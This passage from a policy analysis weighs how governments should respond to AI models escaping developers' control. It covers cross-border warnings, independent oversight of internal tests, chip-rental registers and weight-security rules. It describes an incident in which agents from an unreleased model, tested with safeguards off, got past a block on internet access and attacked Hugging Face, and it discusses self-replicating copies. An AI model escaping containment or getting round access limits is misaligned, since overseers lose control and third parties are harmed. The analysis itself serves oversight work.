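A developer cannot recall a copy on a server in another country, but that country's government may be able to shut it down if warned in time. Existing laws barely provide for such warnings. The American state agencies may pass reports to other parts of government, and the EU's AI Office and national authorities receive reports about incidents in the EU, but none of these rules requires anyone to warn a government on another continent.

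Within five months of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments agreed on a convention that requires a country to notify others if a release of radioactive material might affect them. A similar agreement for AI could require countries to send a short message with the model's name, the date of the escape and the signs by which a provider could recognise a copy. Countries would give up little, since each would keep control over its own companies and its own response.

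Global regulation feels like "an impossible prospect" to Schneier. He may be right about common limits on development, but a duty to warn would require much less of governments. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Brussels was considering a global AI deal after the American midterm elections. An agreement to warn would fail where a government preferred to keep a copy secret. It would work more easily for accidents at private companies, because the home government would gain little by staying silent, and its silence could make other countries suspect it of an attack.

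### Defence or oversight

Schneier and Dillingham draw opposite lessons from the July attack on Hugging Face. Schneier concludes that control has failed everywhere and that policy should turn to defence. Dillingham wants continuous, expert and independent oversight inside the companies that build the models.

Schneier relies on developments outside OpenAI: the free release of Kimi K3, Aisle's results with a cheaper model, and the restrictions that hindered Hugging Face. National rules cannot withdraw models that are already free to download, so he asks the US government to make clear that it will not ban models with advanced cybersecurity skills.

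Dillingham's argument relies on the fact that the attack began during an internal test of an unreleased model whose safeguards OpenAI had deliberately switched off. Denying the model internet access, the simplest barrier, failed. A regulator that examined each model before its release would have been too late, because the most capable and least restricted versions exist inside the company first. Dillingham exaggerates slightly in writing that almost no law lets regulators see this stage. California already requires large developers to send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, by default every three months, though a summary written by the company falls far short of continuous outside oversight.

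Each argument has a weak step. Schneier claims that many models could have carried out the attack, but the evidence covers only finding software flaws, which was one part of what the agents did over several days. Most of the agents also ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. Dillingham's argument is weak because people at OpenAI were watching, saw warning signs in May and June, and did not act on them. Outside overseers would therefore help only if they understood what they saw and had the authority to stop a test.

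The frequency of oversight also matters. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from the House of Representatives, would have a federal centre license independent auditors with access to developers' internal work, but it requires only two audits a year. If each audit took a week, an attack lasting four and a half days would have about a 6 percent chance of overlapping with one. Auditors could still find the traces afterwards, but on average about three months late. Dillingham is right that this is too slow for an escape, because the first weeks matter most. Continuous oversight would cost much more, and auditors who worked beside a company's staff every day might become reluctant to criticise them.

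The two proposals conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Schneier's list of futile controls does not include inspection of a laboratory's own tests. An inspector can make sure a dangerous test has no route to the internet without taking any model away from defenders. Better defence also protects against Chinese open-weight models that no American inspector will see.

They do conflict when an overseer judges a new model too dangerous to release and defenders want it at once. Vetted defenders could use such a model on the developer's servers while the overseer and the company finish their work. Schneier suspects that Hugging Face didn't get special access because of its French origins, so the list of vetted defenders would have to be long and open to foreign firms.

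### Privacy, competition and open-weight research

Critics of these measures can point out that nobody has confirmed that a frontier model has escaped, while the harms would begin at once. A register of everyone who rents powerful chips would show governments which journalists, activists and companies were running their own models, and hackers might steal it. Criminals would look for ways around the checks, so most of the people being watched would be innocent. The danger would be smaller if rules limited the register to large, long-term rentals, kept out the contents of customers' work and required a court order for access, but a later government could change those rules.

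Compliance also takes a larger share of revenue from small companies. A fixed expense of $5 million a year is 1 percent of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million and 0.01 percent for one that earns $50 billion. The state laws exempt companies with less than $500 million in revenue from their most expensive duties, but a requirement for agent identifiers might have no such exemption. Whoever issued the identifiers could also keep competitors' agents out of popular websites, though an open standard with many issuers would make this harder. Early access to strong models raises a similar concern about competition, since the chosen partners gain a head start. The executive order, which warns against "overly burdensome regulation", avoids many of these costs by relying on voluntary cooperation, but this leaves the least careful companies free not to take part.

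Rules on circulating copies could harm open-weight research the most. A law that required developers to be able to observe and stop every copy of their models would in effect ban publishing the weights, as would unlimited liability for whatever strangers did with them. Independent researchers need open-weight models to study AI without a company's permission, and much of what is known about self-replication comes from tests on these models. Lawmakers could instead require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities, including the ability to spread, before publishing its weights, because developers can't correct copies that others have already downloaded.

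This criticism is a good reason to start with measures that would be worthwhile even if no model escaped. Faster patching, access for defenders, protected reports and international warnings also help against human attackers and require little surveillance. Checks on large compute customers have other uses too, such as tracing payment fraud, but they need stronger legal limits. The case for requiring every agent to carry an identifier is weaker for now, because the benefit depends on nearly universal adoption, while the harm to privacy starts as soon as one website requires visitors to prove they are human.

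### Rules for single models worth keeping

Rules on how developers protect their weights would become more valuable after an escape, because every further copy would add to a problem nobody could undo. California's law already requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights and to follow what they publish. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. The auditors must have access to unredacted documents, they may not have a financial interest in the company, and their pay may not depend on the result. These rules spare them some of the pressure on investigators who work only at a developer's invitation.

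Defenders would still need capability test results to decide which systems to protect first. Limited early access would still give time for repairs. Developers should also keep request filters and central shutdown switches for the instances they control, which would far outnumber the escaped copies.

The single-model rules need to cover some smaller models. The three state laws apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but small models could spread most easily because they run on cheap devices. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each text fragment, so a model with 30 billion weights trained on 30 trillion fragments would need about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a twentieth of the threshold. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in the state's law every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and could recommend also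 covering smaller models that have replicated in tests.
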